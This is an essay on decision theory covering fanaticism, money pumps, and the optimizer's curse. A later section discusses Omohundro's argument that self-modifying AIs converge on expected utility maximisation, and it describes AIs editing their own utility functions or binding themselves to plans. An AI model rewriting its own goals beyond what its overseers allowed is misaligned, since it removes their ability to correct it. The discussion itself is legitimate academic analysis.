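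In Russell's example, Kayla has a cough that is probably an allergy, but she skips her mother's birthday in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. Suppose the chance that she has COVID-19 is 2%. Going is worth 10 units if she is healthy and −1,000 if she is infected, and staying at home is worth 0. Going then has an expected utility of 9.8 − 20 = −10.2, so she stays at home. If she can first take a free and accurate test, she will go if it is negative and stay at home if it is positive, which gives her an expected utility of 9.8.

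In general, if the possible answers are $E_1, E_2, \dots$ and $a$ ranges over the available acts,

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,\max_a EU(a\mid E_i)\ \ge\ \max_a \sum_i P(E_i)\,EU(a\mid E_i).$$

The agent can choose a different act for each answer on the left side, but must choose one act for all of them on the right. The left side can't be lower, because an informed agent can always choose the act it would have chosen without the answer. The theorem assumes that the agent will be sure what it has learned and will still maximise the same expected utility afterwards.

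People who break the Independence axiom lose this guarantee. In Allais's second choice, many people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 decides the result, and both options pay nothing if it is above 34. If they first learn that the number is 34 or lower, they must choose between a certain $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, and those who value certainty highly will now take the $2,400. Before the draw, they consider that the worse plan, so they should be willing to pay a little not to hear about the number until they have chosen. Lara Buchak, who defends a theory that departs from expected utility to allow for attitudes to risk, concedes that this is a "somewhat unpalatable upshot".

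Russell and Isaacs also repeat Frank Arntzenius's argument that you should surely follow the advice of a friend who shares your beliefs and values but has learned something new, even if the friend may not tell you what it is. The discounting agent knows without asking that a friend who had looked at the covered coin would advise it to take the bet, but it still refuses. A stronger agent with the same values as a weaker one is in the same position as this friend.

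### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson uses reflection to argue against everyone who rejects fanaticism, including those who don't ignore small probabilities. The argument builds on an old objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be worth 40 units. On this view, the child improves the world if everyone who has ever lived averages 30, but makes it worse if the ancient Egyptians were so happy that the average is 50. The couple would need to study Egyptology before deciding, which seems absurd because nothing they do can affect ancient Egypt.

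Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism need to study Egyptology too, even if they think the total matters rather than the average. They need to if, for example, they violate *Background Independence*, the principle that adding the same known value to every outcome of two prospects never changes which is better. Suppose a charity's utility levels off on both sides of zero, like Pascal's in the previous section, with a scale of 1,000 lives. If the rest of history adds up to zero, the charity will not give up saving one life for certain for less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving any number of lives. If the Egyptians suffered so much that history adds up to minus 10,000 lives, the charity will give up saving that one life for a 1 in 40 million chance of saving a large enough number.

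An agent that satisfies Background Independence can ignore what it knows about Egypt, but its choices can still depend on what it is unsure about. Take a donor who prefers Charity A's one certain life to Charity B's 1% chance of saving 1,000 when the rest of the world's value is known. As Tarsney's argument showed, wide enough uncertainty about that value makes B stochastically dominant, so the donor has to switch. For one life against a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize, Wilkinson's construction uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with a scale of at least a billion lives. Wilkinson finds dependence on uncertainty milder than dependence on known facts, partly because we may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a curve.

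The *Indology objection* moves the uncertainty to a place where there is more left to discover. The Indus Valley civilisation lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE, and archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt. The objection then has four steps:

1. The donor is unsure how good or bad life in the Indus Valley was, and this uncertainty is wide enough to make B stochastically dominant. The donor must therefore choose B.
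2. With years of research, the donor could learn exactly how much value those lives contained.
3. Whatever the figure turned out to be, it would be the same under both charities. By Background Independence, the donor would then prefer A.
4. So the donor must choose B now, while knowing that any possible result of the research would lead them to choose A.

Wilkinson calls this ambivalence deeply irrational. As the donor sees it now, the research can only lead to a worse choice, so the donor should be willing to pay the archaeologists to stop digging. The objection relies on stochastic dominance in the first step, Background Independence in the third, and Negative Reflection for the claim that something has gone wrong in the fourth. It also assumes that there is no limit to how good or bad the past could have been, because otherwise the uncertainty could not have the right shape.

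An agent that discounts small probabilities and considers only the difference its own act makes avoids this objection, as it avoided Tarsney's argument. But it still refuses the bet on the covered coin, which is another failure of reflection.

### The same test for the fanatic

Fanatics also fail the test. In the earlier example, Lin refused to swap her St. Petersburg ticket once she knew what the other one paid. Kosonen describes the reverse case, in which someone holds an improved ticket that pays one dollar more than an ordinary ticket would for every result. Suppose it turns out to pay $17. A fanatic, who values an ordinary ticket above any prize, would give up the $17 and another $100 for an ordinary ticket on a new coin, although that ticket has only a 1 in 64 chance of paying more than $117. The fanatic would make the same trade if the first ticket had paid a trillion dollars.

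As in Tarsney's money pump, the fanatic can foresee this and will pay $50 in advance to prevent the offer, even though turning it down would cost nothing.

Advice from friends does not help. Suppose a fanatic may choose one of two ordinary tickets, and two friends have each seen the result of a different one. Each friend will recommend the ticket whose result they have not seen, whatever the other one pays. The fanatic can know this in advance, and cannot defer to both friends.

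Russell uses this to prove that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together rule out fanaticism. As the green coin argument showed, a fanatic must regard some tickets as better than every prize they can pay. The proof compares two such tickets, decided by separate coins, with the second one's prizes made slightly better. Stochastic dominance implies that the second ticket is better. But the first ticket is better than every prize the second can pay, so Negative Reflection implies that the second ticket is not better, which is a contradiction.

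Kosonen sets this result beside Wilkinson's:

- Stochastic dominance, Negative Reflection and Background Independence together imply fanaticism.
- Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false.

The first result also assumes what Russell calls *Compensation*, that a large enough change elsewhere can always offset a gain or loss in one part of the world. Given that assumption, the three principles contradict one another, so no argument can rely on all three. The Indology objection correctly describes a problem with rejecting fanaticism, but it gives no reason to become a fanatic, because fanatics violate the same reflection principle.

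### Questions with infinitely many answers

A fanatic might reply that reflection only holds for questions with finitely many answers. This restricted form is close to Leonard Savage's *Sure Thing Principle*. In one version, if two options are equally good unless some event happens, the agent should rank them as it would if it knew that the event had happened. A fanatic can satisfy this principle, because the problem with the tickets arises only when a prize can take infinitely many values. The agent with the covered coin violates the principle even though its question has only two answers.

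However, the restriction would also remove the Indology objection. That objection needs uncertainty about the Indus Valley whose tails extend infinitely in both directions, so the archaeologists' question also has infinitely many possible answers. Fanatics who use the restriction to excuse their own violation must therefore excuse the donor's violation too.

The restriction is hard to justify anyway, for the reasons Russell and Isaacs gave against accepting Independence only for finite mixtures. They add that before you look out of a window, there is no finite list of everything you might see. Some philosophers reject such arguments altogether because they think an agent's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, who can each choose rationally and still do badly together. But this defence works equally well for someone who violates the finite principle, so it gives the fanatic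 no advantage over the discounter.

Russell finds a new argument for fanaticism that uses only the finite Sure Thing Principle. It combines this principle with stochastic dominance, Background Independence, Compensation and the assumption that an even chance of a good or a bad outcome is always comparable with getting neither. Anyone who accepts all of these must be a fanatic about gains or about losses.

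For example, suppose the utility of $n$ happy lives is $-2^{-n}$. It rises from −1 towards a ceiling of 0, so no gain is large enough to cause fanaticism. Adding one happy life in ancient Egypt halves every utility, which preserves all rankings. But to keep Background Independence for unhappy lives too, the agent has to extend the same curve to negative $n$, counting each unhappy life as −1. Ten unhappy lives then have a utility of −1,024, and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion, so the agent would rather cause ten unhappy lives for certain than take a one-in-a-million risk of thirty. If the agent bounds utility from below to prevent this, it again needs to know about lives in ancient Egypt before it can choose.

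In the published 2023 version of the paper, Russell calls the situation unstable because the general principles count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of the same principles support it. In the 2024 reply *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson grants that one version of the Egyptology argument is unsound. That version relied on the general principle about distant galaxies, which Russell had shown to conflict with fanaticism. Wilkinson maintains that a more careful version is still compelling.

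### Which principle to give up

The views compare as follows, leaving aside what tail discounters should do with gambles of infinite expected utility:

| View | Stochastic dominance | Reflection, finitely many answers | Reflection, infinitely many answers | Background Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility rises with total value without limit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total value with a ceiling and floor on utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
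| Tail discounting | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Discounting applied only to the difference an act makes | No | No | No | Yes |

Bounding utility above and below does better on this test than any way of ignoring small probabilities. An agent with bounded utility never pays to avoid free information, whether the question has two possible answers or infinitely many. Its choices do depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, but it is always willing to learn more about it.

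Russell describes another kind of bounded agent that satisfies all four principles in the table. It sets separate upper and lower limits on the utility of our part of the world and of the distant part, then adds the two utilities. Egypt adds the same amount to every option's utility, so it never changes a ranking. This agent must give up Compensation instead. Once the distant part is close to its upper limit, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here, and moving the same happy people from one part to the other can change how good the world is.

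Fanatics could try giving up stochastic dominance for infinite gambles. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* shows that a coherent agent with unbounded utilities sometimes cannot be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. Russell finds this hard to accept, because the value of a gamble would depend on which coin flips decide it.

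Negative Reflection may itself be too strong for agents that find some options incomparable. Suppose you think that neither a mountain hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, and that adding a sticker to the hike does not change this. One plan gives you the hike and the sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. Another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first plan is better by stochastic dominance, because it offers the same even chance of each outing plus a possible sticker. Yet once you know how the coin landed, you will think neither plan is better than the other. Preferring the first plan before the toss therefore violates Negative Reflection, even though the case involves no large numbers or small probabilities.

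This makes the Indology objection less troubling for someone who, like Tarsney in *Exceeding Expectations*, requires only stochastic dominance. Before researching the Indus Valley, such a donor must choose Charity B. Afterwards, neither charity is better than the other, so the donor has no reason to regret the choice.

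## Whether an agent would keep the rule or rewrite itself

The agent that would pay $49 to keep a coin covered can foresee its own weakness. People mostly can't remove such weaknesses in themselves, but an AI that could edit its own code might. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would do this and end up maximising expected utility. If he is right, an agent that ignores small probabilities would not keep that rule once it could change it.

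### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts from circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Markets and natural selection tend to remove habits like this, but only the ones that some rival is already exploiting. An AI that examines its own code can look for every possible weakness, and has a reason to remove each one "if it is not too expensive". Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, had already concluded that self-improving systems converge on a design that comes from John von Neumann's work on economics.

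The argument needs five premises:

1. The agent can change how it chooses, and does so when it expects the change to serve its present goals.
2. Any agent that does not maximise expected utility will, in some possible situation, lose resources and get nothing it values in return.
3. The agent wants to prevent such losses even if nobody is exploiting it yet.
4. Preventing them costs less than they do.
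5. The best way to prevent them is to become an expected utility maximiser.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the assumption that AIs would want to improve themselves. Omohundro grants that editing oneself is risky, because a mistake that slightly changed an agent's goals could make it act against its present goals permanently. An agent that ignores small probabilities may also see no reason to change its rule, because it ignores the small chance of meeting an exploiter. To test the argument, we need a case where the agent knows an exploiter is coming.

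### Paying for what was free

Kosonen gives such a case, which works because ignoring small probabilities violates Independence. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. The agent has a ticket with a 0.015 chance of winning prize B, which is 1,000 units of utility. An exploiter announces two offers in advance:

- Before the draw, the agent may pay a fee to lock its ticket, so that it cannot exchange the prize.
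- If the ticket wins and the agent has not locked it, the agent may exchange B for prize A, a 50% chance of 1,000,000 units.

After a win, the agent values A at 500,000 and B at 1,000, so it would make the exchange. It can foresee this before the draw, so it is choosing the route to A if it leaves the ticket unlocked and the route to B if it locks it.

| Before the draw | Chance of the units | Value to the discounter | Exact expected utility |
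|---|---|---|---|
| Route to A | 0.0075 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Route to B | 0.015 | 15 | 15 |

The discounter will pay any fee below 15 to lock the ticket. With a fee of 10, it ends up with 990 units if the ticket wins and loses 10 if it does not. It would have had 1,000 units or nothing if it had refused both offers, which is 10 more in either case. An agent that calculates exactly refuses the lock, accepts the exchange and expects to gain 7,500.

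The more careful versions of discounting have the same weakness. Tail discounting, for example, removes the entire chance of the million but only two-thirds of the chance of the 1,000, so a tail discounter would still pay about 5 for the lock.

Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that an agent can lose money to someone who knows more without being irrational. A convincing money pump therefore has to work on an agent that knows the whole scheme in advance, as this pump does.

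A discounter that can edit its own code does not need to buy the exploiter's lock. Before the draw, it can change itself so that it will keep B if it wins, which raises the value it puts on its ticket from 0 to 15. But it has no reason here to become an expected utility maximiser, because a maximiser with the same utilities would exchange B for A, and before the draw the discounter thinks the route to A is worthless. The money pump gives it a reason to become an agent that keeps to its plans, which is not what Omohundro predicted.

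### A high price for a tiny improvement

Ignoring small probabilities also violates Continuity. Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 0.01 and has a 0.00999999 chance of gaining 1,000,000 units. It values this chance at zero, but would give up as much as 10,000 units to raise it to exactly 0.01, although the increase adds only 0.01 units to its exact expected utility.

Kosonen finds this less damaging than losing 10 units, though it looks worse, because the agent gets something for its money. The exploiter takes on a slightly higher risk of having to provide the prize. Gustafsson likewise calls the argument for Continuity almost a money pump, and concedes that the principle behind it may be less compelling than the ban on paying for what one could keep for free.

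A fanatic can't consistently criticise this, since someone who pays Pascal's mugger also accepts an almost certain loss. But the fanatic at least pays in proportion to the change in probability. As Kosonen notes, a more gradual discount would lower the price the discounter pays, but an exploiter could raise it again by offering a larger prize.

### Ways to avoid paying

An agent could escape the Independence pump by not looking ahead. A *myopic* agent judges each choice as if it were its last. It refuses the lock because it thinks it already has the route to B for free, and if it wins, it exchanges B for A. It makes the same choices as the exact calculator, but only by luck.

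Kosonen reverses the pump to show this. The myopic agent now starts with the route to A, which it values at nothing, and pays 5 to switch to the route to B. If it wins, it exchanges B for A. It is back on the route it started with and has lost 5. Looking ahead would have prevented this loss, but it also makes the agent pay for the lock in the original pump.

Myopia can also undo the discounting. Suppose the threshold is just below 0.01. The agent can first take a 0.01 chance of $10, with a loss of one cent otherwise. If it wins, it can give up the $10 for a 0.01 chance of $10,000, with a loss of $10 otherwise. If it wins again, it can give up the $10,000 for a 0.01 chance of $10 million, with a loss of $10,000 otherwise. A myopic discounter accepts all three gambles, because each chance is just large enough to count. Together they give a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million and an almost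 certain loss. A mugger who could divide a promise into stages like these could persuade a myopic discounter with any threshold.

*Self-regulation*, a policy that Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with circular preferences, does use foresight. The agent avoids, if possible, any option that may lead to a result it would not choose from the full list of results. Kosonen applies this to plans. In the original pump, the possible results are the route to B for free, the route to B for a fee, and the route to A. The agent would choose the free route to B from this list. But locking the ticket leads to the paid route and leaving it unlocked leads to A, so self-regulation favors neither action.

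A narrower policy forbids the agent from paying for a plan it could keep for free. The agent then refuses the lock, but the exploiter can change the scheme. Suppose the agent starts on the route to A and can buy the route to B unlocked for 5 or locked for 10. It knows it would trade B for A if the route were unlocked, so it pays 10 for the locked route when it could have had B for 5.

The agent could also refuse to pay more than necessary for any plan. It would then buy neither version and stay on the route to A. Kosonen thinks this policy is hard to justify, because it rules out paying 10 for the route to B but permits the route to A, which the agent considers even worse. The policy is also easy to evade. In the original pump, the exploiter could offer a locked ticket with a 0.01499 chance of B instead of 0.015. The policy allows the agent to buy this ticket because it is no longer the same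 plan at a higher price.

### Keeping to a plan

*Resolute choice* means sticking to an earlier plan even when one would now prefer to depart from it. A resolute discounter leaves the ticket unlocked, plans to keep B, and turns down A if it wins. Giving up an even chance of a million units for 1,000 is odd, but Kosonen thinks a discounter could accept this.

The negative version of the pump is much harder to accept. With the threshold still at 0.01, suppose the agent has a 0.98 chance of getting 1 unit immediately and a 0.02 chance of reaching a second stage. There it faces a 49% chance of a catastrophe and a 51% chance of 1 unit, but can swap this gamble for a certain 0 units. If it reaches that stage, it will want to swap. Beforehand, however, the probability of the catastrophe is only 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.0098, so the agent ignores it. Under the simplest version of discounting, a plan to keep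 the gamble is then worth 1 unit and a plan to swap it is worth 0.98. The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.02 units to make sure it keeps the gamble.

A resolute agent avoids the fee by committing to keep the gamble. If it reaches the second stage, it accepts a 49% chance of an arbitrarily bad catastrophe for the sake of 1 unit. Kosonen writes that no reasonable theory recommends this, and adds that even a discounter that rejects resolute choice would bind itself to the gamble beforehand if it could.

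That makes the result worse for an agent that can edit its own code, because it can usually lock in its later choice itself. The edit would have to change what the agent will want at the second stage, or the agent would reverse it then. After that edit, the agent would accept the gamble willingly.

A discounter that chooses one complete plan at the start and commits to it can therefore be reflectively stable. It never pays an exploiter for a lock, and it has no later preferences that conflict with its plan. But it gets this stability by accepting the 49% chance of catastrophe. A discounter that decides as it goes along would lose a little money to exploiters, which seems much less bad.

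### Whether avoiding exploitation requires expected utility

One could defend the agent that pays for the lock by saying that it could never really have ended up with B for free, since it would have exchanged B for A. Gustafsson and Kosonen both answer that the agent's first choice may well be sensible given its preferences, but that the preferences are at fault because they prevent it from ending up with B for free.

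Gustafsson also examines six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money pumps:

- An agent that keeps to a plan while preferring to depart from it acts against everything it now cares about.
- An agent that changes its preferences to match the plan has given up the preferences it was supposed to be defending. In Gustafsson's words, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".
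- An agent that makes itself unable to depart from the plan has used an option that the original problem did not include, and an exploiter could make that option expensive.
- An agent that values keeping to its plan for its own sake, whether as a separate preference or as part of the outcome, is honouring a sunk cost.
- An agent that keeps to a plan only when it has no preference for departing from it would still exchange B for A.

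These objections have less force against software. A program may well be able to bind itself using almost no resources, in which case the exploiter has nothing to sell. But a discounter that binds itself no longer decides by its original rule at each choice. Gustafsson is right that the agent does not keep its original preferences, even though it escapes the exploiter.

This may not show that the agent must end up maximising expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, rejects the argument that advanced AI will behave as if it does. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that people often support this claim by citing theorems that do not exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, does not show that agents who violate its axioms will choose plans worse than some available alternative.

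A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved that every voting system must meet Kenneth Arrow's conditions. The comparison is fair, but Thornley's point still matters for predicting what an AI will do. Gustafsson's defence of expected utility relies on further principles of rationality, including the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still open. A resolute agent rejects that principle, and no theorem shows that it must accept it. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* makes a broader comparison with Euclid's geometry, which people also once thought was the only possible geometry.

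Whether an agent would rewrite itself also depends on how much it stands to lose. Armstrong's *Money pumping* distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the agent to exactly where it started, so an exploiter can repeat it until the agent's money runs out. Circular preferences expose an agent to strong pumps. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without any trades, minus the fees, but some of the lotteries have already paid out, so the exploiter needs a new lottery each time. An agent that violates only Independence faces weak pumps. Our discounter loses less than 15 units per ticket, and only if someone arranges the scheme.

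In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh use this gap between theory and practice to argue against Omohundro. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they rarely lose money to the same blatant scheme again and again. An AI that could keep its losses equally small would have little reason to rebuild itself as an expected utility maximiser. Armstrong and colleagues call such maximisers "totalitarian" because they sacrifice anything missing from their utility function for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that did not fully understand its own values might therefore have a good reason not to convert, since it could permanently lose some of them. A group of agents might also agree not to become maximisers so that they could get along. The pressure to convert is strongest where many competitors are looking for weaknesses.

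AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that coherence arguments suggest some pressure on advanced AI towards coherence but do not imply that it must be coherent. This seems about right for an agent that ignores small probabilities. The money pump shows a real weakness, but the agent can respond by binding itself, avoiding exploiters, or accepting an occasional loss.

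An agent that decided to maximise expected utility would still have to choose a utility function. Gustafsson's arguments apply to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. When there are infinitely many, agents with unbounded utility can be money-pumped too, as Tarsney showed with his blue and green tickets. A discounter has another reason to avoid unbounded utility, because it would expect a successor with unbounded utility to give money to muggers and, by the discounter's own calculation, get nothing back. It should be much more willing to become a maximiser with fairly tight upper and lower bounds on utility.

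### When the exact calculator would rewrite itself

Omohundro expects a maximiser to protect its utility function, since an agent that came to want something else would do less for its present goals. But he allows an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. If an agent makes itself value revenge and shows others that it has, they may decide not to attack it. The change then serves the agent's original goals, even though taking revenge would set them back.

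The same reasoning applies to muggers. Suppose an agent that calculates exactly pays 5 units to avoid a threatened loss of 10 million units, and one threat in a million is genuine. Each payment prevents an expected loss of 10 units, so it looks worthwhile. But as word spreads that the agent pays, 10,000 people a year come to threaten it, which costs it 50,000 units. If everyone knew that it always refused, perhaps only ten people a year would threaten it, and its expected loss from refusing them would be 10 × 10 = 100 units. The agent should therefore, by its own exact calculation, stop deciding case by case and become an agent that always refuses.

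*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an advanced AI might change its utility function by adding a large penalty for yielding to blackmail. For this to make sense, the AI must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of the new function. The AI might meet the last condition by showing its code or having a trusted program inspect it. A stranger who cannot verify the penalty will make the threat anyway.

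The AI also needs a definition of blackmail. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An opponent who refuses to accept less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who insists on $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista who will not hand over a latte without payment. If the AI defines blackmail too broadly, it will refuse ordinary trades. Commitments can also conflict. If both agents have made themselves unable to accept less than $80, they get nothing, and an AI that cannot yield may meet a blackmailer who has made itself unable to back down.

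The AI's original goals may also not survive a series of such changes. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and adopt its values to avoid a war. The mixed values favor this second change, but it is a disaster for the first AI's original goal of making paperclips. That AI could have guarded against this by refusing any later change that was bad by its original utility function, but its allies would then have trusted it less.

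### Threats with no limit

Miller and colleagues also apply their proposal to Pascal's mugging. Someone tells the paperclip AI that they control an infinite universe and will wipe out paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a few resources. The AI might comply even if it gives this claim a probability of only $10^{-12}$, so it might want to change its utility function so that complying is no longer worthwhile.

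A fixed penalty does not achieve this. If the AI treats yielding as equivalent to losing $10^{20}$ paperclips, the mugger only has to threaten more than $10^{32}$ paperclips. The penalty would have to grow with the threat or be infinite, and an AI with an infinite penalty would also refuse a real robber who could easily destroy it. Alternatively, the AI could stop counting any harm that someone threatens to extract payment, but that again requires a definition of blackmail.

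Before it makes any of these changes, the AI has to judge them by its old utility function, which still includes the threatened harm. Let $q_R$ be the yearly probability that the harm happens if the AI adopts a policy of refusing, $q_P$ the probability if it adopts a policy of paying, $M$ the size of the harm and $S$ the payments it saves by refusing. Refusal is better only if

$$(q_R-q_P)\,M<S.$$

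In the calculator example, refusing led to ten threats a year, one in a million of them genuine, so $q_R$ was $10^{-5}$. If genuine threateners always spare those who pay, $q_P$ is zero. Refusing saves about 50,000 units, so it is the better policy if the harm is below 5 billion units. Above that, the calculator should go back to paying, and a mugger can always threaten a harm that large.

If threateners sometimes break their word, the policy argument may hold however large the harm is. Suppose one genuine threatener in 100 does the harm even after the agent pays. A policy of paying attracts 10,000 threats a year, so $q_P$ is now $10{,}000\times10^{-6}\times0.01=10^{-4}$, which is ten times $q_R$. Refusing then makes the harm less likely, so it is better whatever the size of the harm. But if only one in 10,000 breaks its word, $q_P$ is $10^{-6}$, and paying is better once the harm is large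 enough. $q_P$ equals $q_R$ when one in 1,000 breaks its word.

With unlimited stakes, then, the AI has to know which policy makes the harm more likely, and even the smallest difference in probability matters. A being from outside the simulation might ignore agents that never pay, since threatening them is pointless, or it might punish them for adopting that policy. The assumption that remote possibilities cancel failed for the same reason. Miller and colleagues think an AI that was by far the most powerful agent would not need to change itself for the sake of others. But even that AI could not dismiss the mugger, who claims a power outside anything it can observe.

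The policy argument is weaker still against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward instead of threatening harm. Refusing discourages swindlers, but it also gives up any chance that the offer is genuine. If the reward has no limit, that chance outweighs any money the policy saves. An agent that pays might do worse if swindlers took all its money before a genuine benefactor arrived, but an exact calculator would account for that risk and save its money for the most promising offer.

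A limit on utility makes the policy argument much easier to use. If the calculator could lose no more than a billion units in any outcome, its expected loss from the ten threats would be at most 10,000 units a year, and it could refuse them all without knowing how often threateners from outside the simulation keep their word.

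## Simple rules that correct for error

So far, the agent doing the exact calculation has started with the right numbers, such as that one threat in a million is genuine or that a missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. When those numbers are wrong, calculating more precisely does not correct the error. A rule of thumb that departs from the calculation may then do better, and having a faster computer is not a reason to drop the rule.

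### The best-looking option

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes an executive whose analysts recommend an investment with a large expected value. The analysis seems fair, but she is still a bit sceptical. The paper shows that she is right to be, even if the analysts' errors average out to zero.

Suppose that several options are all truly worth 0, and that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average. But the agent picks the option with the highest estimate, which here is just the one with the luckiest error. With three options, the winning estimate averages 0.85. A formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, gives the figures for wider searches:

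| Options | Average estimate for the winner | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 0 |

An agent that examines a million options expects three times as much value from its choice as one that examines ten, but gets the same amount. To widen its search from 1,000 options to a million without becoming more overoptimistic, an agent has to reduce its errors by a third.

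The argument holds even when errors are not normally distributed and options differ in value. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, so on average it is at least as high as that option's true value. The option the agent picked cannot be worth more than that.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.21. The original paper gave these overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a mistake in the simulation.

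The curse does more damage when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first box holds 50 coins, and its label is exact. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels can be off by up to about 20 in either direction and range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the first box.

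A wider search can then make the agent worse off. Suppose it knows that one familiar option is worth 2, and it estimates the value of some speculative options, each truly worth 0, with a standard error of 1. With 10 speculative options, there is a 21% chance that at least one looks better than the familiar option, so the agent gets 1.6 on average. With 100, it gets 0.2. With 1,000, it almost always picks a worthless option. An agent that ignores speculative options gets 2 every time. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer’s curse* describes the same pattern, in which a more powerful search finds less value on average when the errors are uneven, and eventually does worse than choosing at random.

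More computing power helps with only some errors. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* defines an option's true expected value as the one you would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A faster computer brings an agent closer to that value but does not correct a faulty measurement or a false theory. One commenter on the post hoped that a superintelligence would suffer less from the curse than people do, while another expected the problem to be about as serious, because the universe will always be more complex than any model of it.

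### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $V$ has a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat v=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m).$$

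The fraction is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences. If all the options are truly equal, $\tau$ is 0 and every estimate shrinks to the mean. If real differences and errors are equally large, each estimate moves halfway to the mean. With $m=0$ and $\tau=\sigma=1$, the option with the highest estimate out of a million looks worth 6.9, and its corrected value of 3.4 is right on average. So a wide search still helps, and the agent knows how much to expect from it.

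Choosing the option with the highest corrected estimate does not reintroduce the curse. Each corrected value is the average true value of options with that estimate, so the fact that an option came first gives the agent no reason to lower its value further. The correction leaves the ranking unchanged if all the errors are the same size, and otherwise moves less reliable options down.

The prior can come from the options themselves. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that a paper of his and Smith and Winkler's both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as draws from a common distribution. The website BeerAdvocate uses a simple version. It adds ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the average for all beers, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores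 4.70.

The BeerAdvocate example comes from *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell used the correction against speculative claims. He was answering donors who multiply a series of rough guesses and act on the result. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 would save two lives through medical research. If you took the guess literally, you would let the child drown and spend the $1,000 on research.

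Karnofsky applied the same formula to Pascal's mugging. Suppose experience has given you a prior for the value of your actions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth $X$, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of $X$. The corrected value is

$$\frac{X}{X^2+1},$$

which is just under $1/X$. A claim of 10 is worth 0.099 and a claim of 100 is worth 0.01, so beyond a certain point the mugger loses by promising more. Karnofsky contrasts this with giving the claim a 99.99% chance of being worthless. That sounds cautious, but it values the claim at $0.0001X$, which grows without limit.

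The formula also supports one of Karnofsky's rules of thumb, which is to put more weight on conclusions backed by several unrelated lines of analysis. If 100 independent estimates of an action's value are all 10, each with an error of 10, their combined error is only 1. The corrected value rises from 0.1 with one estimate to 5 with all 100.

Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, gave a different defence of such rules in the comments. He compared explicit expected value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but would take too much computation. This defence no longer applies to an agent that can do the computation, but Karnofsky's still does for as long as the agent's estimates are unreliable.

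### Claims that do not shrink

Karnofsky's answer to the mugger depends on the shape of the prior. The density of a normal distribution ten standard deviations from the mean is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, times its density at the mean. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that such a prior virtually rules out enormous values before anyone looks at the evidence. Like the leverage penalty, this prior would also make an agent very slow to recognise a genuine offer.

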